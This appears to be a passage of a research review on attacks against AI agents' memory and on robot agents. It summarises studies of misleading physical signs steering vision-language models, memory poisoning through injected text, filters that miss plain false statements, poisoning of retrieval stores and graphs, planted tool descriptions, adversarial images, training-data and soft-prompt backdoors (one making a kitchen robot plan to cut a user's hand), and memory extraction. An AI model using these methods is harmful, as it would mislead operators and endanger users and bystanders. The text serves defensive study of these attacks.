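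| Task | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

GPT-4o hardly ever made these mistakes without the sign, so the sign caused nearly all of its errors. InternVL was wrong in a third of the driving trials even without the sign, which raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates on new images to its better reading of text. A stronger model may therefore write fewer false captions but be easier to steer with a sign.

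The researchers removed each part of the search in turn and found that wording mattered most. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with good colours but poor wording succeeded 6.3 percent of the time, signs with good wording in plain colours 25.5 percent, and signs with both good wording and good colours 72.8 percent. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the team can't yet fully explain why appearance makes such a difference. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in their examples, so people nearby might not understand a sign's purpose.

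For the physical test, the team drove a small robotic car in a university building and parked a second car in its path. GPT-4o gave the command to go in 4.3 percent of trials without a sign, 87.8 percent with a printed sign on the parked car, and 92.5 percent with the sign beside it. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 17.4, 54.3 and 42.1 percent. The trials scored the models' commands for photographs taken by the robotic car's camera under different lighting, so the rates measure wrong decisions, not collisions. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but told it to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

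That explanation reads more like a mistaken belief than obedience. In a simulated flight test, a sign reading "Safe to land" drew the drone to the hazardous roof in 92 percent of runs, compared with none without the sign. The label on the civilian car, "POLICE SANTA CRUZ", contained no instruction. So the task with the highest success rate used only a false statement, the kind of content that data poisoning relies on.

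CHAI tested how agents chose actions from camera images, but not what a robot would remember after someone removed the sign. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. A robot can't avoid the problem by ignoring all text, because it needs to read a real "aisle closed" notice. Burbano and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which already have trouble with road workers who direct traffic using signs.

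### Four ways into the store

Dash and colleagues asked how outside text becomes a lasting entry in memory. They describe memory as (S, W, R) and divide the write function W into four channels, which differ in what triggers a write and what determines its content. In each of the following examples, aisle 7 is clear and an attacker wants the robots to stay out of it.

An injection can be an explicit command. For example, a notice on a rack might tell robots to remember that aisle 7 is closed. The model mistakes the notice for a legitimate instruction and stores the claim. The notice both triggers the write and supplies its content, so the model doesn't judge whether the claim is relevant.

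**Standing policy.** The operator has told the model in advance to save anything useful about routes. The model then reads a notice that aisle 7 is closed for floor repairs. The notice doesn't mention memory, but the model saves the closure because it is useful to know. Dash and colleagues found that such policies tend to be vague, with wording like "relevant or important information", so the model has to interpret what to save. Robot designs use this channel too. In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), a household robot's agent is prompted to turn each step of experience into new or revised records, which are the only way earlier experience can reach a later task.

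When the model's context fills up or a shift ends, the software has the model summarise the context in a few lasting notes. If the claim about aisle 7 appears on the rack, on a pallet label and in a delivery document, the model may treat the repetition as a sign of importance and keep the claim. The summary may omit that all three copies came from unknown sources. An attacker can also make the text long enough to fill the context, triggering a summary while the false claim is still there.

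The robot acts on the notice, detours through aisle 9 and delivers its load. The software treats the delivery as a success and saves the route as a reusable procedure for reaching the loading bay. The procedure may not mention aisle 7, so deleting the entry "aisle 7 is closed" later could leave the detour in place. Dash and colleagues add that when agents refine their own procedures, each error-free run seems to confirm the planted step, and later steps may come to depend on it.

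Embodied agents are starting to keep procedures of this kind. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes local discoveries in one file and general operating instructions in another. Its notes refer to the recorded episodes they are based on, so someone would at least be able to trace the detour to the notice.

In the agents that Dash and colleagues analysed, all four channels typically lacked a check between the model's decision to save an entry and its storage. ReMEmbR's route is simpler than any of the four, because its software stores a caption for every clip without a model selecting which ones to save. If the captioning model repeated a false notice as fact, that caption would be stored too.

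### MPBench: how often the attacks work

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to measure these attacks and ran it on two software assistants, OpenClaw and HERMES. Both are agents with long-term memory that can work with files, email, calendars and the web, and both ran on the language model GPT-OSS-120B with their default instructions and memory settings. The benchmark has 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless cases to check for false alarms.

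Each test has two stages. In the first, the assistant receives an ordinary task involving a document, email or other material that contains the attacker's text. When the session ends, a second language model checks the memory for the attacker's intended entry or a paraphrase of it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all cases in which it finds one. Only these cases go on to the second stage, in which the assistant gets a related request in a new session and the second model checks whether the response reflects the planted entry. The retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of these cases in which it does. The researchers compared a sample of the model's judgements with human ones and report that the two agreed.

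The six attack classes use four channels. Two classes use explicit commands, two rely on the standing policy, one uses summarising, and one uses the creation of procedures from experience. OpenClaw doesn't create such procedures, so the last class applies only to HERMES.

| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw ASR | OpenClaw RSR | HERMES ASR | HERMES RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
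| Conditional command | An order that takes effect when the user gives a common reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition before summarising | One claim in several wordings | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary-looking fact | A false statement with no command | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | An invented record of a successful task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
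| Planted step in a procedure | A harmful step within a working task | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Averaged over the two assistants, the ASR is 50.46 percent and the RSR is 41.05 percent. The RSR excludes attacks that failed at the first stage, so it should not be read as the share of all attacks that affect behaviour. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same warning about another experiment that scores writing and later use separately.

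The share of attacks that succeed from start to finish is the product

ASR × RSR.

For conditional commands on OpenClaw, this is 0.679 × 0.138, or about 9 percent. The same calculation, averaged over all classes, gives about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for HERMES. Neither average alone shows how much the assistants differ, and a single figure for "agents" would be inaccurate for both.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each assistant writes to and retrieves from its memory. HERMES saves entries more permissively and condenses its memory at a threshold of only 2,200 characters. It also loads that memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of each session, so a planted entry is present whether or not it is relevant. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model decides to search it. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't change these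 settings one at a time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

On HERMES, a direct order to remember something had the lowest write rate of the six attacks, well below that of an ordinary-looking false statement. Conditional commands did much better than direct orders on both assistants, perhaps because the user's own "yes" seems to authorise the write.

In the benchmark's email, messaging and web tasks, the assistant received the attacker's text directly in its context, labelled as external data, with an instruction not to trust it. A deployed assistant would fetch the text through its own tools, possibly without such a warning. The rates also come from one language model.

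*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) partly fills that gap. It tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with five memory systems on 155 sequences of everyday office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacker's text appeared once, in the result of a tool call. All five systems were susceptible, though to very different degrees, and tailoring the text to a particular memory system raised attack success by roughly 2 to 31 percent.

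Yang and colleagues also distinguish a planted entry that stays in memory from new entries that repeat it. A robot that avoids aisle 7 because of a false entry might log "took aisle 9, aisle 7 closed". This new entry has a recent date and looks like an independent observation. Deleting the planted entry would leave the new one in place, and a rule that prioritises recent entries would favour it.

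### Why filters miss a plain false statement

Developers already use filters that scan incoming text for injected commands. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on MPBench, at first without modification. The table separates attacks with detectable patterns, such as commands or suspicious repetition, from those that read like normal content.

| Filter | Parameters in its model | Patterned attacks caught | Normal-looking attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
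|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 86 million | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 8 billion | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 279 million | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 70 billion | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

Every filter did worse on normal-looking attacks. These filters check for signs that someone is giving the model an order, and "aisle 7 is closed for floor repairs" has none. A false notice can have exactly the same words as a true one, so a filter can't tell them apart from the words alone. It would need information about who put up the notice or whether anyone is repairing the floor.

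Some normal-looking attacks do contain suspicious details. In one of the researchers' examples, a network guide sends people to an unfamiliar web address to re-enter their passwords, which a careful reader might question. PromptArmor's 42.5 percent may partly reflect such clues. A false aisle closure has fewer of them, so the filter could do worse in a warehouse than on the benchmark.

Training the filters on memory attacks helped only a little. PIGuard's overall detection rate rose from 38.3 to 47.7 percent, and it came to detect both kinds of attack at nearly the same rate, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 0.3 to 5.3 percent. CommandSans improved more clearly. Its detection rate rose from 52.3 to 61.0 percent, and its false alarm rate fell from 45.0 to 8.7 percent. An adapted PromptArmor caught slightly fewer attacks than the original. Dash and colleagues conclude that defences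 need to examine what the agent is about to store, as well as what it reads.

The best filter, PromptArmor, would also be hard to run onboard because its model is more than 20 times the size of the one that captioned video on the ReMEmbR robot. PIGuard is small enough for an onboard computer, but without modification it missed more than four in five normal-looking attacks. In a fleet of 100 robots, even a 1 percent false alarm rate could flag thousands of harmless entries a day, and someone would have to decide what to do with them.

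### What would have to hold for robots

The agents in MPBench and *MemoryDojo* were software assistants that did not control machines. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, warns that lasting memory poisoning could make a robot repeat unsafe physical behaviour. That is a reasonable expectation, but the rates for software assistants don't show how often it would happen in robots.

At least one physical robot has the same kind of memory as an agent in the benchmark. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) describes PHILIA, an assistant that controls Astribot's S1 robots and takes its long-term memory from OpenClaw. PHILIA keeps facts, preferences and lasting instructions in text files and searches them when they seem relevant. In one demonstration, a user mentioned usually having sandwiches and espresso for breakfast, and PHILIA later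 used that memory to guide a robot's task. The paper reports how reliably requests reach the right robot skill, but its measurements don't include attacks.

The benchmark results carry over only if the attacker's text reaches the model that writes the memory. PHILIA accepts messages and can use web searches, so text could arrive by much the same digital routes as in MPBench. A robot that learns only through its camera is harder to reach, because a printed sign has to be legible in the few frames that the software keeps, and the captioning model has to repeat the sign's content and not just mention a sheet of paper. CHAI shows that a printed sign seen through a camera can influence a decision, but not that the sign's content would survive captioning and storage.

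For the injection to work, the system must also let free text into the store, as ReMEmbR does with every caption. In Yammine and colleagues' fleet system, the only stored text is ready-made, so an attacker can't choose the words of an entry. A misleading scene might still cause the wrong verdict, and the stored video tokens could later reproduce the words of a sign.

Then retrieval has to return the entry when it would affect what a robot does. A fleet with millions of entries can't load them all at once as HERMES does, so it has to search them as OpenClaw does, and OpenClaw's RSR was much lower than HERMES's. But OpenClaw's model can skip the search, whereas ReMEmbR answers questions by searching. A question about aisle 7 would very likely match an entry that names aisle 7, although true entries about the aisle would compete for the few places in the search results. If the fleet shares a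 store, a sign that one robot reads could also affect all the others.

Finally, the entry has to change the robot's behaviour despite any later checks. PHILIA treats a retrieved memory as background, not as a command. It checks the current scene, the user's authorisation for the action and the robot's readiness, and leaves motion and collision safety to software on the robot. Checks like these should catch a false "aisle 7 is clear", because the robot will see the pallet when it gets there. They offer much less protection against a false "aisle 7 is closed". The robot would take another route, every movement on it would be safe and authorised, and the entry would go uncorrected, like a false "traffic" verdict on the fleet map.

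## Data poisoning: planted records and training examples

Data poisoning covers records planted in a store and examples planted in a model's training data. It overlaps with prompt injection, because a false notice that a model copies into memory is also a planted record. But poisoning doesn't require an instruction or a misreading by a model. The system stores, retrieves or learns from the planted item as it would from a genuine one.

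Suppose aisle 7 is clear again and an attacker wants the robots to stay out of it. With access to the fleet's server, the attacker could write "aisle 7 is closed" directly to the store. Without that access, the attacker could change what a robot records by dragging a pallet across the entrance while the robot passes, or by altering the image on its way from the camera to the store. The attacker could also corrupt the captioning model's training data so that the model reports a blockage whenever a certain mark is in view. The store would have no false entries at first, but the robot would add them when it saw the mark.

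When an attacker places a pallet for the system to record, a filter can find nothing wrong with the entry because its caption, time and position are all accurate. The entry becomes misleading only when the attacker drags the pallet away.

### Early attacks on retrieved text

PoisonedRAG is a 2024 attack on language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) report in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* that it succeeded 90 percent of the time by planting five texts for each targeted question. The attacker had to know the question in advance so that the system would retrieve the planted texts.

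AgentPoison, also from 2024, applied the idea to the memories of agents. The attacker plants examples in the memory and searches for a trigger phrase that makes retrieval return them whenever the phrase appears in an instruction. *FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) later tested this attack on AgentDriver, a system that uses several language-model agents to plan a car's path. An attack counted as successful if the planned path strayed more than three metres from the human driver's path or hit something. AgentPoison succeeded in 80.6 percent of scenes, but AgentDriver failed the same test in 15.5 percent without an attack. With a six-metre threshold, the rates were 50.6 and 2.5 percent.

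*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that needs no trigger. The attacker gives a software agent an ordinary-looking document that contains runnable code. The agent runs the code, which builds a memory store that mixes normal records with invented accounts of successful tasks. For each later task, the agent searches its memory once by matching words and once by comparing embeddings, then combines the two lists, so a planted record has to rank highly in only one. The attack depends on the agent running code it finds in documents, which a robot that only captions video would not do.

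### One planted rule among 60

Solanki and colleagues attacked a system they had built to command a group of military robots. It stores 60 rules, 20 each on workflow, rules of engagement and the robots' capabilities. When an operator gives a command, the system retrieves the three most similar rules and passes them to the language model Llama 3.2, which assigns actions to the robots. The researchers ran the system in simulation, with three drones, two ground vehicles and one other robot guarding five gates.

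Their attacker can add rules to the store but can't change existing ones. The attacker also knows which embedding model the system uses and how the store divides its rules into categories, but not what the operator will say. The attack therefore aims at the average command. If φ(q) is the embedding of a command q and Q is a set of typical commands, the target is

ē = (1 / |Q|) · Σ φ(q).

Commands at one site use much the same words for gates, vehicles and patrols, so a rule with an embedding close to ē is fairly similar to most of them. To reach the model, the planted rule only has to score higher than the legitimate rule that would otherwise rank third.

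The published example uses a planted rule that sends every machine to the north gate. The table paraphrases the three rules the system retrieved for each of two commands.

| Command | Rank | Rule | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure all the gates | 1 | Planted: all machines report to the north gate | 0.8436 |
| | 2 | Keep at least one machine at every gate | 0.8315 |
| | 3 | After an incident, check that the other gates are still covered | 0.8215 |
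| Unknown vehicle approaching the west gate | 1 | Respond to operator commands within ten seconds | 0.8521 |
| | 2 | Start the identification procedure for unknown vehicles | 0.8390 |
| | 3 | Planted: all machines report to the north gate | 0.8310 |

For the first command, the planted rule ranks first by only 0.0121, and the rule just below it requires the opposite. For the second command, the planted rule ranks third, so a system that retrieved only two rules would have left it out. The top result for that command is a rule about response times, which isn't especially relevant but still outranks the rule about unknown vehicles.

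Across 20 test commands, this single planted rule reached the model's context 17 times, or 85 percent. Solanki and colleagues express the amount of poisoning as a rate,

ρ = M / (N + M),

where N is the number of legitimate rules and M the number of planted ones. One planted rule among 60 gives 1/61, or 1.6 percent, and twenty give 20/80, or 25 percent. With five planted rules (7.7 percent), the context held an average of 2.65 planted rules out of three, so the model saw hardly any legitimate policy. Adding more made little difference because there were few places left to take.

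The poisoning rate is a poor guide to the risk for stores of other sizes. One false entry among a warehouse fleet's millions is a tiny percentage, but it can still reach the model if few true entries match the question more closely. Rule bases may have only one or two rules on a subject, which probably makes them easier to poison than logs with hundreds of genuine sightings of the same aisle.

The 85 percent figure also measures only how often the planted rule reached the context. Solanki and colleagues don't report how often Llama 3.2 followed it and left a gate unguarded. In the first example, the context would have contained both the planted rule and the rule that contradicts it, and the model could have followed either.

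### Did the detector give perfect protection?

The same study presents a detector, CLD-KB, that kept every planted rule out of the context at every poisoning rate the researchers tried. It gives each retrieved rule two scores and blocks the rule if either is suspicious. One score comes from a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that draws a boundary around known good examples and flags anything outside it.

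The other score uses the three categories. A normal rule should be close to some rule in its own category and further from the others. A planted rule that mixes the vocabulary of all three should be about equally far from each. The detector calculates

spread(r) = max_c d(r, c) − min_c d(r, c),

where d(r, c) is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between rule r and the nearest rule in category c. To take invented numbers, a normal rule at distances of 0.08, 0.30 and 0.34 has a spread of 0.26, while a planted rule at 0.20, 0.24 and 0.29 has a spread of 0.09. CLD-KB blocks any rule with a spread below 0.17.

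The software retrieves ten candidates, removes the blocked ones and forwards the best three that remain. It also permanently deletes blocked rules from the store. CLD-KB caught all 24 planted rules in the test set, flagged none of the 60 legitimate ones and added about 7 milliseconds to each mission.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers tested the detector on the same 60 legitimate rules they had used to set it up. As published, the formula for the spread doesn't exclude the rule being scored from its own category, so every original rule is at distance zero from its category. This widens the rule's spread and protects it from being blocked, an advantage that a new legitimate rule would not have.

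The support vector machine may have a similar weakness. It calculates the similarity between two rules as e^(−0.1 · D), where D is the squared distance between their standardised embeddings. With 768 dimensions, D averages about 2 × 768 = 1,536, so the similarity between two typical rules is practically zero. By this rough calculation, the machine would flag almost any rule that isn't nearly identical to one of the originals. It would catch planted rules but also legitimate additions, which the software would then delete.

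The attacker also did not try to evade the detector. The researchers set the threshold at 0.17, between the legitimate rules, which all scored above 0.20, and the planted ones, which all scored below 0.15. An attacker who knew this could write a false rule in the vocabulary of a single category. Solanki and colleagues expect the support vector machine to catch such a rule, but leave attacks of this kind to future work.

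The comparison with other methods also leaves the value of the category score unclear. A one-class support vector machine alone caught all 24 planted rules, with one false alarm. CLD-KB blocks whatever either part flags, so adding the category score can't have removed that false alarm, and a different threshold in the support vector machine must have.

To score each mission, a second language model checked the rules in the context against a verified copy of the store and marked any rule missing from the copy as planted. If the operator has such a copy, the software can use a simpler defence than a detector and compare every retrieved rule with the copy directly. CLD-KB also needs a clean set of rules when it starts. If the attacker gained write access before then, the detector would learn the planted rule as normal.

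The method therefore suits a small rule base that rarely changes, where any unfamiliar entry is suspicious. It would be hard to apply to a store of observations, where every legitimate entry is new.

### False relations in a shared graph

A planted sentence has no effect on a graph memory until the software turns it into a relation between objects. Attacks designed for plain text often fail at this step, or attach the claim to the wrong object. In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) developed an attack that avoids both problems and requires only an ordinary user account and one message.

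A relation has the form (a, r, v), where a is an object, r a type of relation and v a value. Suppose the graph holds (aisle 7, status, clear). The attacker sends a message that the software is likely to convert into (aisle 7, status, closed). Because the object and the type of relation match, the false value is stored alongside the true one. The graph systems in the study did not resolve the conflict, so a later question about aisle 7 could retrieve both values and leave the model to choose.

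The researchers attacked medical, shopping and office assistants that used mem0's graph memory, with GPT-5.5 extracting the relations and answering the questions. They followed each planted claim through the system:

| Step | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The software stored the claim as a relation | 95.8% |
| It attached the relation to the intended object | 95.8% |
| Retrieval returned the relation for the target question | 94.8% |
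| The assistant gave the attacker's answer | 93.8% |

Once retrieval had returned the false relation, the assistant almost always gave answers consistent with it. Stating the false claim in a message succeeded in 28.9 percent of cases, and the best earlier attack, adapted to the same setting, succeeded in 43.5 percent. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 98.4 percent before the attack and 97.3 percent after it, so routine monitoring of answer quality would probably not reveal the attack.

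Luo and colleagues also had a model rephrase each malicious message before storage. On a smaller sample, the success rate was 91.3 percent with or without rephrasing, because rephrasing preserves the object, the relation and the value. They suggest that a graph should instead check for conflicting values and verify who has the authority to change them, but they did not test these defences.

The attacker must share a store with the victim and guess a question the victim will ask. Guessing would be easy in a warehouse, where people will certainly ask about numbered aisles. The attacker also needs a write channel that turns free text into relations. The robot graph of Riva and colleagues builds its nodes from camera detections, so a typed message could not enter it.

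In a fleet's knowledge base, a false entry would also compete with more true entries about the same subject. Before each attack, Luo and colleagues added 20 interactions on other subjects and one honest interaction on the target. Raising the 20 to 40 left the success rate at 90 percent, but the extra interactions were also on other subjects. A fleet that passes aisle 7 all day would store many true relations about that aisle, and the researchers did not test whether one false relation would prevail over them.

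### Planted tools in driving systems

A driving system may also keep a library of functions, small programs that its agents call to find nearby objects or predict their movements. Each function has a text description, and a model reads these descriptions to decide which function to call. The library is therefore also a store of entries, but its entries describe tools instead of places.

Long and Li planted functions in the libraries of AgentDriver and a second system, AgentThink. Each function's description contained a sample call in the format the model normally produces, because models trained on such formats tend to copy them. AgentDriver called the planted function 98 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent when the description contained only a misleading statement and 18.3 percent when it was normal. The function then returned false information about the road, which the other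 agents used to plan the car's path.

With the six-metre threshold, the attack succeeded in 82.3 percent of AgentDriver's scenes and 79.5 percent of AgentThink's, compared with about 2.5 percent for either system without an attack. The share of planned paths that hit something rose from 0.25 to 4.58 percent on AgentDriver, so most successes were large detours rather than collisions. The scenes came from recordings of real streets, and no car drove the planned paths. Long and Li also tried eight defences that reworded text, marked it or added warnings. The best lowered the success rate at a three-metre threshold from 86.3 to 78.7 percent.

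Long and Li say their attacker can alter only the library, as a compromised supplier might. That is still a lot of access, because the planted function has to run on the vehicle to return false data, and someone who can run code there has other ways to cause harm. The more general lesson is that descriptions affect which functions the model chooses, since changing only a function's description made the model choose it more than five times as often.

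### Altered images in long-term memory

An attacker with no access to the store may still poison it through the images a system saves. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) describes LUCID, an attack on chat assistants that remember users' pictures. LUCID changes each colour value in an image by at most 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice.

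Small changes to an image's pixels can have a large effect because a vision model computes the image's embedding from all the pixels together. If thousands of tiny changes push the embedding in the same direction, the embedding of a salad picture can end up close to those of burger pictures. The attacker calculates the changes using three publicly available vision models and relies on the assistant's own model responding similarly.

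The attacker must intercept the image before the assistant stores it, but needs no access to the assistant's model, its memory or the text of the conversation. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the attacker could intercept the image through a compromised image host or a malicious software component between the camera and the assistant.

They tested five memory systems with GPT-4o. In some tests, the conversation already described what was in the picture. In others, the picture introduced a new topic, so the memory held nothing to contradict it.

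| Memory system | Picture already described | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| AUGUSTUS | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| MuRAG | 81.5% | 75.0% |
| Mem0 | 61.8% | 37.5% |
| NGMemory | 37.2% | 81.3% |
| UniversalRAG | 79.3% | 56.3% |

Bouzidi and colleagues report overall success rates of 61.6 percent for described pictures and 58.4 percent for new topics, although the five figures for new topics average 58.8 percent. All five are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 questions, so the differences between systems may be partly due to chance.

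For described pictures, an attack counted as successful if the assistant's answer resembled the attacker's chosen image, whether or not the answer was correct. The number of correct answers fell by only about 17 percent, because the surrounding text often contained the information that the altered picture hid. A robot's camera frames usually have no such text, so altering them could do more damage.

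Reaching those frames would be harder, though. LUCID alters a digital file, so an attacker would need access to the robot's software between the camera and the store. Printing the altered image and hanging it in the aisle might not work, because the pattern would have to survive changes in distance, angle and light. Even mild damage weakened it. In an experiment with a smaller model and four of the memory systems, blurring the images cut the average success rate from 35.9 to 15.6 percent, and heavy JPEG compression cut it to 18.8 percent. Bouzidi and colleagues warn that newer attacks may withstand blurring and compression.

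Checking the stored text helped much less. Using a language model to review each new caption had no effect on the success rate, because the caption of an altered image is fluent and plausible. Detecting the problem would require comparing the caption with the original camera image.

### How few training documents suffice

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the models that write and read the store. A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it because the model behaves normally at all other times.

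Researchers used to measure this threat as a percentage of the training data. In one earlier experiment, they assumed that an attacker had to control 0.1 percent of it, which would require more documents as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

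Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

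The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. To poison 0.1 percent of those tokens, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length.

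Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the larger amount of clean data they are trained on. It may also matter that clean text never contains the trigger, so training on it does not teach the model to unlearn the triggered response.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Fine-tuning may be the more realistic way to poison a robot's model, because an operator who adapts a captioning model to one warehouse will use far less data than the developer did. The operator may also take that data from the fleet's own recordings, in which case a false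 entry in the store could become a training example.

The ReMEmbR robot's captioning model has three billion parameters, which is within the range of sizes in the study. But the study tested text models, and the behaviour they learned, producing gibberish, is a simple one. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training. It is therefore not known whether 250 documents could make a captioning model misreport one aisle.

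### Trigger words in robot planners

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, put backdoors into models that plan a robot's actions. In the arrangement they studied, many robots share one large language model on a server. Each robot adds its own soft prompt, a small set of numbers that training has adjusted to steer the shared model towards that robot's work. For a request x, such as "make coffee", the plan is

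y = F(P ⊕ x),

where F is the shared model, P is the soft prompt and ⊕ means placing one after the other.

The attacker either supplies P's training data or has access to where P is trained, but can't tamper with the robot or the shared model. P is trained so that ordinary requests lead to correct plans, while requests containing a trigger word lead to harmful plans that the robot can carry out. In a simulated household, adding the invented word "herical" to a request made a kitchen robot plan to cut the user's hand in 100 percent of trials. Al Nahian and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on a physical robot in a controlled laboratory.

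In one attack, researchers trained up to 20 trigger words into a single soft prompt. Many existing defences look for one word with an unusually strong link to one bad outcome. Spreading the attack over many words weakens each link and lets the attacker switch words if one arouses suspicion.

Someone still has to get the trigger word into the request. In the published attack, the attacker types it. A planner that adds retrieved entries to its context might also receive the word from a caption or a sign, so a harmless-looking entry could set off a backdoor that someone else installed. Al Nahian and colleagues did not test this.

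### Why deleting entries cannot repair a poisoned model

If someone plants a false rule in the store, deleting it removes the attack, provided that nothing else has copied the rule. A backdoor is different because it lies in the model's parameters, here written θ. The model uses them to answer a question q,

answer = f_θ(q, R(S, q)),

and also, in many systems, to write new entries,

S′ = W_θ(S, x).

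Deleting entries changes S but not θ. Suppose a captioning model has learned to report a blocked aisle whenever it sees a certain sticker, and someone puts that sticker in aisle 7. The operator finds the false entries and empties the store. On its next pass, the robot sees the sticker and writes "aisle 7 is blocked" again. With a backdoor like MuTRAP's, a request containing a trigger word could produce a harmful plan even if the store were empty.

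To remove a backdoor, the operator has to replace the part that holds it, which may be hard to identify. Reinstalling the shared language model would not remove a MuTRAP backdoor, because the attack leaves that model clean and puts the backdoor in the robot's soft prompt.

Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave one model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. An operator who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to check whether the backdoor is gone.

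Replacing the model doesn't correct the entries the old one wrote. The operator still has to find and recheck them, which requires provenance, a record of which model wrote each entry and when.

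## Privacy leakage from stored observations

Privacy leakage occurs when information from a store reaches someone who should not have it, whether or not the information is true. Suppose a robot records that a worker sat down in aisle 7 at 08:15, and a colleague later obtains that entry from the fleet's assistant. The leak leaves the store S unchanged, and deleting the entry afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure.

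What counts as private depends on the person and the place. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists workplace routines and medical conditions among the things robot data may reveal, and notes that an image may be harmless in a warehouse but highly sensitive in a hospital room. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test for shared agent memories. The test takes each user's privacy preferences from survey responses, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another.

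### How secrecy affects truth

A leak can make false entries easier to plant. Solanki and colleagues' attacker already knew the store's embedding model and categories, and the attack on graph memories had to match an existing relation. An attacker with a leaked warehouse store would see whether entries use "aisle 7" or "A7" and how captions are usually worded. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) notes that existing attacks on vector databases require knowledge of users' queries or the embedding model.

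Researchers have tested the two halves of this chain separately. The extraction experiments below stop once the attacker has the content, while the poisoning experiments start with an attacker who already has the necessary knowledge. It is reasonable to infer that an attacker could use extracted content for poisoning, but these experiments have not tested that link.

Redacting stored observations to protect people's privacy can also introduce errors into the record. If an operator blanks part of an image or deletes an entry, a model may fill the gap with a guess. The experiments below do not test this effect, since they measure only what leaks or what models recognise as private.

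### Questions that draw out entries

Stored observations may leak private information even without an attacker. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research group whose shared assistant learns one member's crystallography methods. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the assistant's summary may reveal that member's unpublished work.

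*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested whether an attacker could extract stored requests from two software agents, one for health records and one for online shopping. Each agent held 200 records of earlier requests, and the attacker could only send new requests. Thirty attacking requests extracted 50 private requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. These would help an attacker predict what users will ask next and so plant an entry that retrieval will return.

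Retrieval limited the attack because each request could expose at most four records, and some requests returned the same ones. When the health agent's memory grew from 50 to 500 records, the number extracted rose only from 31 to 59, so the share fell from 62 to 12 percent. Thirty questions would reveal a tiny fraction of a fleet's millions of entries, but an attacker interested in one worker needs only the entries about that person.

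A store of images and captions is closer to a robot's memory. In *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, Al-Lawati and Wang (2026) built such stores from four public image collections, one of them medical. The attacker already has a picture and submits it with a plain written request to find out whether the store contains it and, if so, what its caption is. The software retrieves the five closest matches, and one of three open vision-language models answers.

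The models' answers correctly revealed whether a picture was in the store in 89 to 99 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing, since half of the test pictures were stored. The models returned the exact caption for 41 percent of medical images on average, and for 75 percent of the simpler ones. Rotating the stored copy reduced the number of exact captions by up to 72 percent.

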